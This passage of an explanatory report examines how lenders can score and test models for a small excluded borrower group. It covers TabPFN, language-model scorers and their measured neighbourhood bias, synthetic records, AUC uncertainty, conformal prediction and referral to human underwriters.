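TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was largest when rows or defaulters were scarce, but adding data helped more than using a better model. At 750 rows, switching from CatBoost to TabPFN-3 raised the AUC by 0.023, while training CatBoost on 40 times as many rows raised it by 0.077.

Even the smaller samples had more defaulters than the lender's 16. The 750 rows include those set aside for testing and validation, so about 480 remained for training. At these datasets' average default rate of roughly 20%, about 94 of those would be defaulters, nearly six times as many. In the other experiment, the smallest of the six datasets, with 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, would still contain about 59 defaulters at the 0.25% rate. Baesens and colleagues acknowledge that they cut their small samples from large portfolios and did not test portfolios that were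 small to begin with.

A small subset of a large portfolio also represents that portfolio, but the lender's 200 loans don't represent the excluded group. TabPFN-3 may need fewer loans than CatBoost to learn how approved borrowers repay, but it will still predict the same risk for refused applicants as for approved borrowers with the same features. The benchmark's data generally have this selective labels problem too, and its main results don't report accuracy by group.

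TabPFN-3 also understated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points on average, while CatBoost tended to overstate the rate. If TabPFN-3 understated the excluded group's 8% default rate by 1.42 points, it would predict about 6.6%. A lender can correct this by shifting all its predictions upwards, but it would have to estimate the shift for the excluded group from 16 defaults.

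### Newer models and missing groups

TabPFN-3 is no longer the strongest model of its type. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks models on 51 datasets from many fields using Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. TabPFN-3 scores 1,626, its successor TabPFN-3.5 scores 1,859, and another model, Kumo-Tabular, scores 1,957. On the usual Elo scale, the 233-point gap between the two TabPFN versions means that the newer one wins about four comparisons in five. The credit benchmark therefore probably understates what current models can do with ordinary loan data.

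The newer results are less clear for groups that are absent from the training data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) includes tests on subgroups that the models had not seen, such as a new country or a new hospital. Conventional neural networks that had been tuned and combined still did best on these tests. TabPFN-3.5 matched the strongest rival only when the comparison was limited to tables of 100,000 rows or fewer. Most lenders' tables for an excluded group are far smaller than that, so the second result is more relevant, though it comes from the model's developer.

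In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested an earlier version of TabPFN on data with some people deliberately removed. They discarded 70% of a subgroup of women who worked long hours from census data used to predict income, and 70% of the minority students with high admission test scores from data on law students. They then trained each model on 500 of the remaining records and measured its overall accuracy and how much its error rate differed between groups among people with the same actual outcome.

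In the census data, TabPFN, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and logistic regression all had an accuracy of 0.81. The gap between groups was 0.34 for TabPFN, 0.33 for the forest and 0.37 for logistic regression. In the law data, the gap was 0.33 for TabPFN, 0.23 for the forest and 0.27 for logistic regression. Liu and colleagues write that TabPFN had the smallest gap in the law data, but in their own table both other models had smaller ones. They suggest that learning from artificial tables cannot make up for real people who are missing from the data, which seems right.

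Developers can also build a fairness goal into pretraining, as in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which aims for similar rates of favourable predictions, or of errors, across groups. This may change how a model treats the group members in its data, but it adds no records of those who are missing.

### Language models as scorers

A large language model can also score an applicant. The lender writes the applicant's row as text, for example "Occupation: market trader. Age of oldest account: 4 months", and asks whether this person will default. The lender can include a few past loans and their outcomes before the question. Researchers call it zero-shot prediction when the lender includes none. Either the model outputs a probability, or the lender calculates one from how likely the model is to answer "yes".

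A language model's prior knowledge is of a different type from TabPFN's. The model can use what its training text contains about occupations, debts and late payments, so it has some basis for a prediction before it sees any loans. But it makes poor use of additional examples. *LATTLE* (Kowsar, Akhter and Samad, 2026) cites studies in which language models' performance often got worse with more than 32 examples, so most of the lender's 200 loans might add nothing.

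In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) tested a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the Taiwanese credit card data. They gave it six defaulters and six repayers as examples and asked it to predict default for 2,000 other clients. Its AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest trained on 24,000 clients and 0.73 for logistic regression. The language model did well for a model given only 12 examples, but researchers have used this dataset since 2009, and the model's training text may have included it. Telling the model to act as a random forest made no significant difference. Adding the forest's prediction to the prompt raised the AUC to 0.78, which was no better than the forest alone. Feeding the language model's answers into the forest did not improve the forest.

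*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores applicants without using any labelled loans. Ordinary code first calculates warning signs from an applicant's records, such as an instalment paid five or more days late. A language model built for yes-or-no decisions then reads these with the application and answers two questions, one about the applicant and one about the riskiness of the applicant's occupation. The score is the product of the probabilities for the two answers. The researchers tested the system on loans from Home Credit, a consumer lender, and from Lending Club, and compared it with models trained on labelled loans.

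| Method | Labelled loans | AUC, Home Credit | AUC, Lending Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (JevRisk) | 0 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| Logistic regression | 300 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Logistic regression | 1,000 | 0.640 | 0.629 |
| Logistic regression | 3,000 | 0.673 | 0.653 |
| TabPFN (2025 version) | 300 | 0.580 | 0.597 |
| TabPFN (2025 version) | 1,000 | 0.628 | 0.630 |
| TabPFN (2025 version) | 3,000 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

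At Home Credit's default rate of 8%, 300 loans include about 24 defaulters, which is close to the lender's position. At that size, the language model was clearly better than either alternative, which is the best evidence for using one on a small group. But all of these AUCs are low, and the lender would still need some repaid and defaulted loans to check that the scores work for its own applicants.

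The question about occupation is a problem for street traders. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the model gave a labourer's occupation a 0.36 probability of being high-risk and a police employee's 0.05. If both had the same repayment record and the same answer to the first question, say 0.20, the labourer's score would be 0.072 and the police employee's 0.010, so the labourer would rank as riskier because of his job alone. The question greatly harms some applicants but barely helps the lender. Removing it lowered the AUC only from 0.628 to 0.627 for Home Credit and from 0.651 to 0.644 for Lending Club. The researchers left out applicants' gender but did not test for bias between protected groups.

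### Stereotypes and poorly documented people

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight language models for bias. The researchers took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a copy of each, keeping the income, debts and loan but changing the neighbourhood to a mostly White one with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. The models then decided both versions.

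Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. Their average gaps were 12.0, 8.8 and 4.1 percentage points, and the widest gap was 20.6 points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. The fourth model had almost no gap in its decisions but gave more reasons for its denials in minority neighbourhoods. A model adapted for finance cited poor credit history more often for those neighbourhoods, although the prompts contained no information about credit history.

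Instructions to be fair did not work reliably. Telling one model to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Agarwal and colleagues did not test larger commercial models, and they used a prompt format the models had not been trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective.

The prompts also lacked credit scores, savings and length of employment, and the researchers suspect that this made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. An applicant with a thin credit file is missing the same information. If the neighbourhood's racial makeup is removed from the prompt, a model with little else to go on may rely on whatever remains, such as the occupation.

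Language models also appear to know less about people in poorer countries. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, asked four models to predict how satisfied 64,000 people in 64 countries were with their lives, based on their answers about topics such as income and health. On a ten-point scale, the models' average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a linear regression. Their errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. Satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere. Adding research findings from poorly covered countries to the prompt helped but did not close the gap.

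These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the results concern life satisfaction rather than loan repayment. Still, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found the same relationship with income and internet use on an unrelated question. If it holds for lending, a language model's predictions about a trader in a cash economy would depend largely on what its training text contains about borrowers elsewhere, and the lender would have few local loans to check them against.

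### What artificial defaulters can't add

Training on artificial tables makes TabPFN better at drawing conclusions from real rows. Other synthetic records imitate real rows, usually to give a model more defaulters to learn from. SMOTE places each new record on a line between two real defaulters. Researchers train generative models to reproduce the patterns in whole records. To build a diffusion model, for example, they add random noise to real records in small steps until only noise remains, and train a network to reverse the steps. The network can then turn fresh noise into new records.

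Suppose 10 of the lender's 16 real defaulters in the excluded group (62.5%) have irregular incomes. A generator that imitates them well produces 1,000 artificial defaulters, about 625 of them with irregular incomes. An analyst who treats these as real people would calculate a 95% interval for the share with irregular incomes of about 60% to 66%, while the interval from the 16 real people is about 39% to 86%. If the true share is 50%, a sample of 16 will include ten or more people with irregular incomes about 23% of the time, and the artificial records would then make the lender confident in a wrong figure.

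This holds for any generator, however sophisticated. Let θ stand for the facts about the group that the lender wants to know. If the generator has learned about the group only from the real records, then

P(θ | real records, artificial records) = P(θ | real records)

so the artificial records don't change what the lender should believe. They also can't represent a type of defaulter that the generator has never seen. A type that makes up 10% of the group's defaulters has a 19% chance of being absent from a sample of 16. If the lender also trains the generator on other borrowers, the artificial records do contain outside information, but it is information about those other borrowers, with the usual risk that borrowing it makes predictions for the group worse.

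### When artificial records help

Artificial records can still reduce overfitting. Suppose a model predicts an outcome y as w·x, where x is a feature and w its weight. The lender makes many copies of each row and adds random noise ε to x in each copy, with an average of zero and a variance of s². The average squared error over the copies is then

average of (y − w(x + ε))² = (y − wx)² + s²w²

The first term is the ordinary error on the real row. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weight, which discourages the model from giving a feature a large weight because it happens to fit a few rows. This is useful with 16 defaulters and 30 features. The lender could also add the s²w² penalty directly instead of making the copies.

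Simple methods did at least as well in Datta and Prahallad's test. They trained a random forest on the Taiwanese data, which has plenty of defaulters, and tried several ways to give defaulters more influence. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of defaulters a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.458 |
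| SMOTE | 0.511 |
| Diffusion model | 0.526 |
| Copying real defaulters | 0.537 |
| Giving defaulters more weight | 0.538 |

The diffusion model beat SMOTE on some measures, but its results varied more from run to run. A classifier could also partly distinguish its artificial defaulters from real ones, with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. The data include each client's sex and education, but the study reports no results by group. Artificial rows did help a small group in the simulations described earlier, though its members were not real borrowers.

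Artificial records may be more useful for sharing data. A lender that can't legally hand over its customers' files might give another lender artificial versions. The second lender has never seen the real borrowers, so the artificial records would give it new information, but at most as much as 16 real defaults would, however many rows the file has.

Generating records does not protect privacy by itself. Each of the 16 real defaulters lies at the end of several of SMOTE's lines, so someone with enough artificial records could find where the lines meet and recover the real people's data. Differential privacy guarantees that any one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The usual method is to add random noise to the totals from which the generator learns.

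The noise distorts counts for small groups far more than for large ones. With ε = 1, a single count needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the lender releases 30 counts about its defaulters, such as how many have irregular incomes, and splits ε evenly among them, the standard deviation for each count rises to about 42. That is about 1% of a group of 4,000 defaulters, but more than twice the size of a group of 16.

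## Testing a model on a small group

When a group has few loans, a model is hard to test as well as to train. Holding back a fifth of the excluded group's 200 loans leaves 40 for the test, and only about three of them will be defaults.

### How uncertain a small group's AUC is

An AUC compares defaulters with repayers, so its precision depends on how many there are of each. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the variance (the squared standard error) of a measured AUC as

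[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of defaulters and n₀ the number of repayers. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that the model ranks two random defaulters as riskier than one random repayer. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that it ranks one random defaulter as riskier than two random repayers. Medical researchers use the formula to check whether they have enough patients. In *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, 41 patients of one type and 152 of the other gave a standard error of about 0.047.

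At the excluded group's default rate of 8%, an AUC of 0.75 would have these margins:

| Test loans | Defaults | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.169 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| 200 | 16 | 0.072 | 0.61 to 0.89 |
| 1,250 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| 2,500 | 200 | 0.020 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

With three defaulters, the interval includes both a useless model and a perfect one. The lender can get closer to the second row with cross-validation, in which it trains on four-fifths of the loans, tests on the rest, and repeats this until it has tested on every loan once. Even then, it couldn't tell a poor model from a very good one. More test loans also wouldn't remove the bias from testing only on approved applicants.

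The last two rows match the usual rules of thumb of at least 100 events for an AUC and 200 for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) give these numbers in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* but regard them as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the population. To show how unstable a small test is, they simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about zero to 30% across the tests.

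### A thin-file group with 37 positive cases

A group can look large but contain too few cases of the outcome that matters. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* tests its model on a group of 1,559 "thin-file" people, meaning those with a low score on an index of education, phone access and formal employment. The data come from household surveys in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda and include no loans or credit files. The outcome is whether a person owns a bank account.

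About 37 people, or 2.4% of the group, own an account. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.044 for an AUC of 0.80, so the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.71 to 0.89. Doubling the number of people with accounts would reduce the standard error to 0.031, while doubling the number without accounts would barely change it.

The researchers chose account ownership because they knew of no public African dataset on loan defaults that also records gender, location and education. They treat it as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all. They concede that people may lack an account because no branch is nearby, which has nothing to do with whether they would repay a loan.

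Their hybrid model starts with a logistic regression scorecard and adds a correction from an XGBoost model trained on the scorecard's errors. The correction gets more weight when the scorecard's prediction is close to 50%. The table shows the AUCs.

| Model | All 4,705 test cases | Thin-file group | 95% interval, thin-file group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.854 | 0.782 | 0.700 to 0.852 |
| XGBoost | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.785 to 0.923 |
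| Hybrid | 0.869 | 0.840 | 0.770 to 0.911 |

The hybrid's AUC is 0.015 higher than the scorecard's for everyone and 0.058 higher for the thin-file group. The paper presents this fourfold difference as support for one of its two hypotheses, but gives no confidence interval for the 0.058. Both models were tested on the same people, so their errors partly cancel, and whether the interval includes zero depends on how much they cancel. If the correlation between the two AUC estimates is 0.5, the interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.13. If it is 0.9, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.09. XGBoost alone did slightly better than the hybrid.

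The calibration results are weaker than they look. The paper describes the hybrid's calibration in the thin-file group as well preserved, but its average error of 2.8 percentage points is larger than the share of the group who own an account, 2.4%. The hybrid's Brier score of 0.023 is much better than the scorecard's 0.043, although predicting 2.4% for all 1,559 people would give the same score as the hybrid.

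The hybrid relied slightly less on the XGBoost correction for thin-file people than for everyone. The researchers' other hypothesis was that it would rely on the correction more, since the scorecard has less data on this group. They measured the scorecard's share by dividing its prediction by the sum of that prediction and the size of the correction. This share averaged 0.718 for the thin-file group and 0.703 for everyone. Their explanation is that the scorecard confidently predicts "no account" for most thin-file people, which leaves the correction with little weight.

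They also found that the correction played a large part in the predictions for 66% of rural respondents and 48% of urban ones, and for 68% of people with no more than primary schooling and 36% of the rest, with no gap between men and women. Decisions that rely heavily on the correction are harder to explain to an applicant or a regulator. Some of the gap comes from measuring the correction as a share of the total prediction. A correction of three points makes up 38% of the total when the scorecard predicts 5%, but only 6% when it predicts 50%, so the share will tend to be larger in groups with few account holders, whose predictions are low.

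### Why many small groups look unequal

A lender that tests its model on dozens of small groups will measure large gaps in accuracy between them, even if the model is equally accurate for all of them. If a model is right about exactly 80% of people in every group and the lender tests it on five groups of 1,000, chance alone will typically put the best and worst groups about three percentage points apart. Splitting the same 5,000 people into 100 groups of 50 will typically widen the gap to about 28 points.

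Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six ways of summarising such gaps, including the difference between the best and worst groups and the variance across groups. All six came out too high in their simulations. For the variance, they give the exact size of the error:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

In the example with 100 groups, the true variance between groups is zero and each group's sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, so the observed standard deviation will be about 5.7 points. An analyst can subtract the sampling variance from the observed variance to estimate the true variance, as a lender does when it estimates how much to pool small groups.

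A confidence interval for the result needs a further correction. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the analyst draws many new samples at random from the people in the data and recalculates the figure for each. The original data already contain chance variation and resampling adds more, so the analyst has to subtract roughly twice as much. Lum and colleagues tested this on 100 small groups in four scenarios, which combined equal or unequal group sizes with equal or unequal true accuracy.

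| Correction | How often a 95% interval contained the true variance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 15% |
| Subtract the sampling variance once | 0% to 68% |
| Subtract the bootstrap's extra variance too | 93% to 99.7% |

The researchers then trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 in American census data. Without the correction, the share of high earners the model identified seemed to differ significantly by race and by age. With it, the intervals for these differences included zero.

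An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing medical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and reports the smallest gap each test could detect. For the lender's data, that gap would be large. If the model wrongly approves half of the majority's defaulters, a test on 16 defaulters from the excluded group would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 35 percentage points.

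### Better estimates for small groups

Many audits drop the smallest groups or merge them into "other". In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), Herlihy, Truong and colleagues tested ways to keep them. They trained a model to predict which diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and treated its performance on 73,988 other admissions as its true performance. They repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000 and divided each into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and one, Hispanic women aged 80 or over, had six.

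Two of the methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, shrink each group's result towards the overall average. The researchers' own method fits a regression to the model's performance:

performance for a group = overall level + race effect + age effect + gender effect + effect of this exact combination

They also include other features, such as the group's average number of hospital visits. A penalty keeps each effect at zero unless the data clearly support it, and larger groups count for more. The estimate for the six Hispanic women therefore relies mostly on data from other Hispanic patients, other patients over 80 and other women.

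All three methods were much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The regression tended to do best on those small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better on larger ones. The regression's 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Narrowing an interval by 20% normally takes about 56% more test cases, so at best the regression would make a test on 16 defaulters as precise as a standard test on 25. If the model fails Hispanic women over 80 in a way that it fails no one else, six patients are too few for any of these methods to detect it.

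### How sure can a lender be about one applicant?

As with the ovarian tumour models, a model can perform well overall even when its individual predictions are very uncertain. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, the plausible risk for some individuals ranged from about 0 to 1 when the training data contained 456 people.

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to each prediction. It gives each loan applicant a prediction set, which can be "repay", "default", both, or occasionally neither. A 95% guarantee means the set will include the real outcome at least 95% of the time, provided past and future borrowers come from the same population.

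A guarantee for all applicants together is of little use to a lender. If 8% of borrowers default, predicting "repay" for everybody meets a 90% guarantee and misses every defaulter. The lender therefore needs a separate guarantee for defaulters, and another for each group. Suppose it has trained its model on other borrowers, so that it can use all 200 loans to the excluded group for calibration, the step that sets the thresholds. A new applicant from the group has a predicted risk of 3%. Using a formula set out in *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025), but comparing the applicant only with past borrowers who had the outcome in question, the lender proceeds as follows:

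1. Count the group's past defaulters whose predicted risk was 3% or lower. Say there were two.
2. Calculate (2 + 1) / (16 + 1) = 0.18.
3. Rule out "default" only if the result is 0.05 or less. Here, "default" stays in the set.
4. Repeat the calculation for "repay", counting the past repayers whose predicted risk was 3% or higher.

Even if none of the 16 defaulters had a predicted risk as low as the applicant's, the result would be 1/17, or 0.059, which is above 0.05. So the lender can never rule out default for anyone in this group, however safe the applicant looks. It can rule out repayment, because there are 184 past repayers to compare with. If the majority has 4,000 past defaulters and the model ranks both groups equally well, with an AUC of 0.75, nearly a quarter of majority applicants will get the set "repay", but nobody in the excluded group will.

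The set "default" is also easy to misread. Of 1,000 applicants from the excluded group, about 66 would get it, and about 46 of those would repay. The guarantee limits how often the method rules out repayment for people who will repay, but it doesn't give the chance that a person with the set "default" will default. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns against reading the guarantee as a statement about one particular set.

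With three more defaults, making 19, the smallest possible result is 1/20. The lender could then clear applicants whose predicted risk is lower than that of all 19 defaulters. But the 95% figure is an average over many possible calibration samples. If all 19 came from the 90% of defaulters with the highest predicted risk, the method will miss more than 10% of the group's future defaulters. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds that such shortfalls are common when calibration sets are small.

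Calibrating on all groups together would give the excluded group more definite answers, but the method might then miss far more than 5% of that group's defaulters. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), a guarantee for every individual is provably impossible without assumptions about the data. Other methods compare each applicant with similar past cases instead of a fixed group, but some of these may produce needlessly large prediction sets when calibration cases are scarce, according to *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026).

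### Passing a case to a person

A lender can let its model abstain, so that a person decides the cases the model is unsure about. In the example, the model would refer about 93% of the excluded group's applicants to a person. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstaining can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse abstention in consumer credit under British law. They argue that it gives well-documented applicants a quick, consistent procedure and everyone else a slower one that depends on the individual loan officer. If that disadvantages a protected group, it may be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the lender can justify it. They prefer to show the loan officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but say it is unclear whether this improves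 decisions.

Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is highest at a predicted risk of 50%. It does not depend on how much data the prediction is based on. An 8% risk has an entropy of 0.40 whether the lender estimated it from 200 loans or 20 million. A lender using entropy alone would therefore refer applicants with high predicted risks and could overlook those it knows least about.

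Referring difficult cases to people makes sense only if people decide them better, and the largest experiment found the opposite. A car-loan company randomly assigned about 2 million applications to software or to human underwriters, according to slides for *Rise of the Machines*. The paper (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, which a model would be likely to refer.

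Loan officers can improve lending decisions when they have information the model lacks. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose officers make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. The officers added more profit when they gathered more information that isn't in the standard data, and less when they were tired or distrusted algorithms. In another field experiment, which the researcher Tian Lu discusses in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers saw the reasons behind a model's recommendations. When they overruled the model mainly because its reasons contradicted each other, they refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones. Frequent disagreement with the model made decisions worse.

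Referring a market trader to a loan officer is most likely to help if the officer visits her stall or reads her rent receipts. An officer who sees only the same nearly blank file has no more information than the model.

Referring applicants to a human reviewer can also end in refusal without anyone deciding against them. Lenders may require a human review for people with thin credit files, McLean explains in *Manual underwriting*, a guide from the American lender Rocket Mortgage. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for riskier borrowers, required one until August 2016 for applicants with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* that lending to low-score borrowers rose by 10.3% after the FHA let software approve these applicants. They detected no rise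 in late payments among borrowers with similar debts, although the insured pool became riskier because more people borrowed heavily. The human review had evidently kept out many people who would have repaid.

Dropping the review raised lending by 10% for White borrowers and 1% for Black borrowers. Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of that difference to lenders' approvals and the rest to demand for loans.

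In 2019 the FHA resumed sending more high-risk applications to manual review. Analysts expected that many of these loans would never get FHA insurance, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA's Revised Policy* (2019). Banker & Tradesman's *New Standards Expected to Depress FHA Mortgage Activity Among Small Lenders* reports that many smaller lenders refuse to do manual reviews because the resulting loans are harder to sell to investors. Those lenders therefore turn down applicants who are referred for manual review.

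A lender with too few staff gets the same result. If it refers 934 of 1,000 applicants from the excluded group but can review only 200, the other 734 get no decision, and the lender gets no repayment data from them. Yet at the group's 8% default rate, only about 38 more loans would produce the three defaults its model needs before it can clear anyone in the group.
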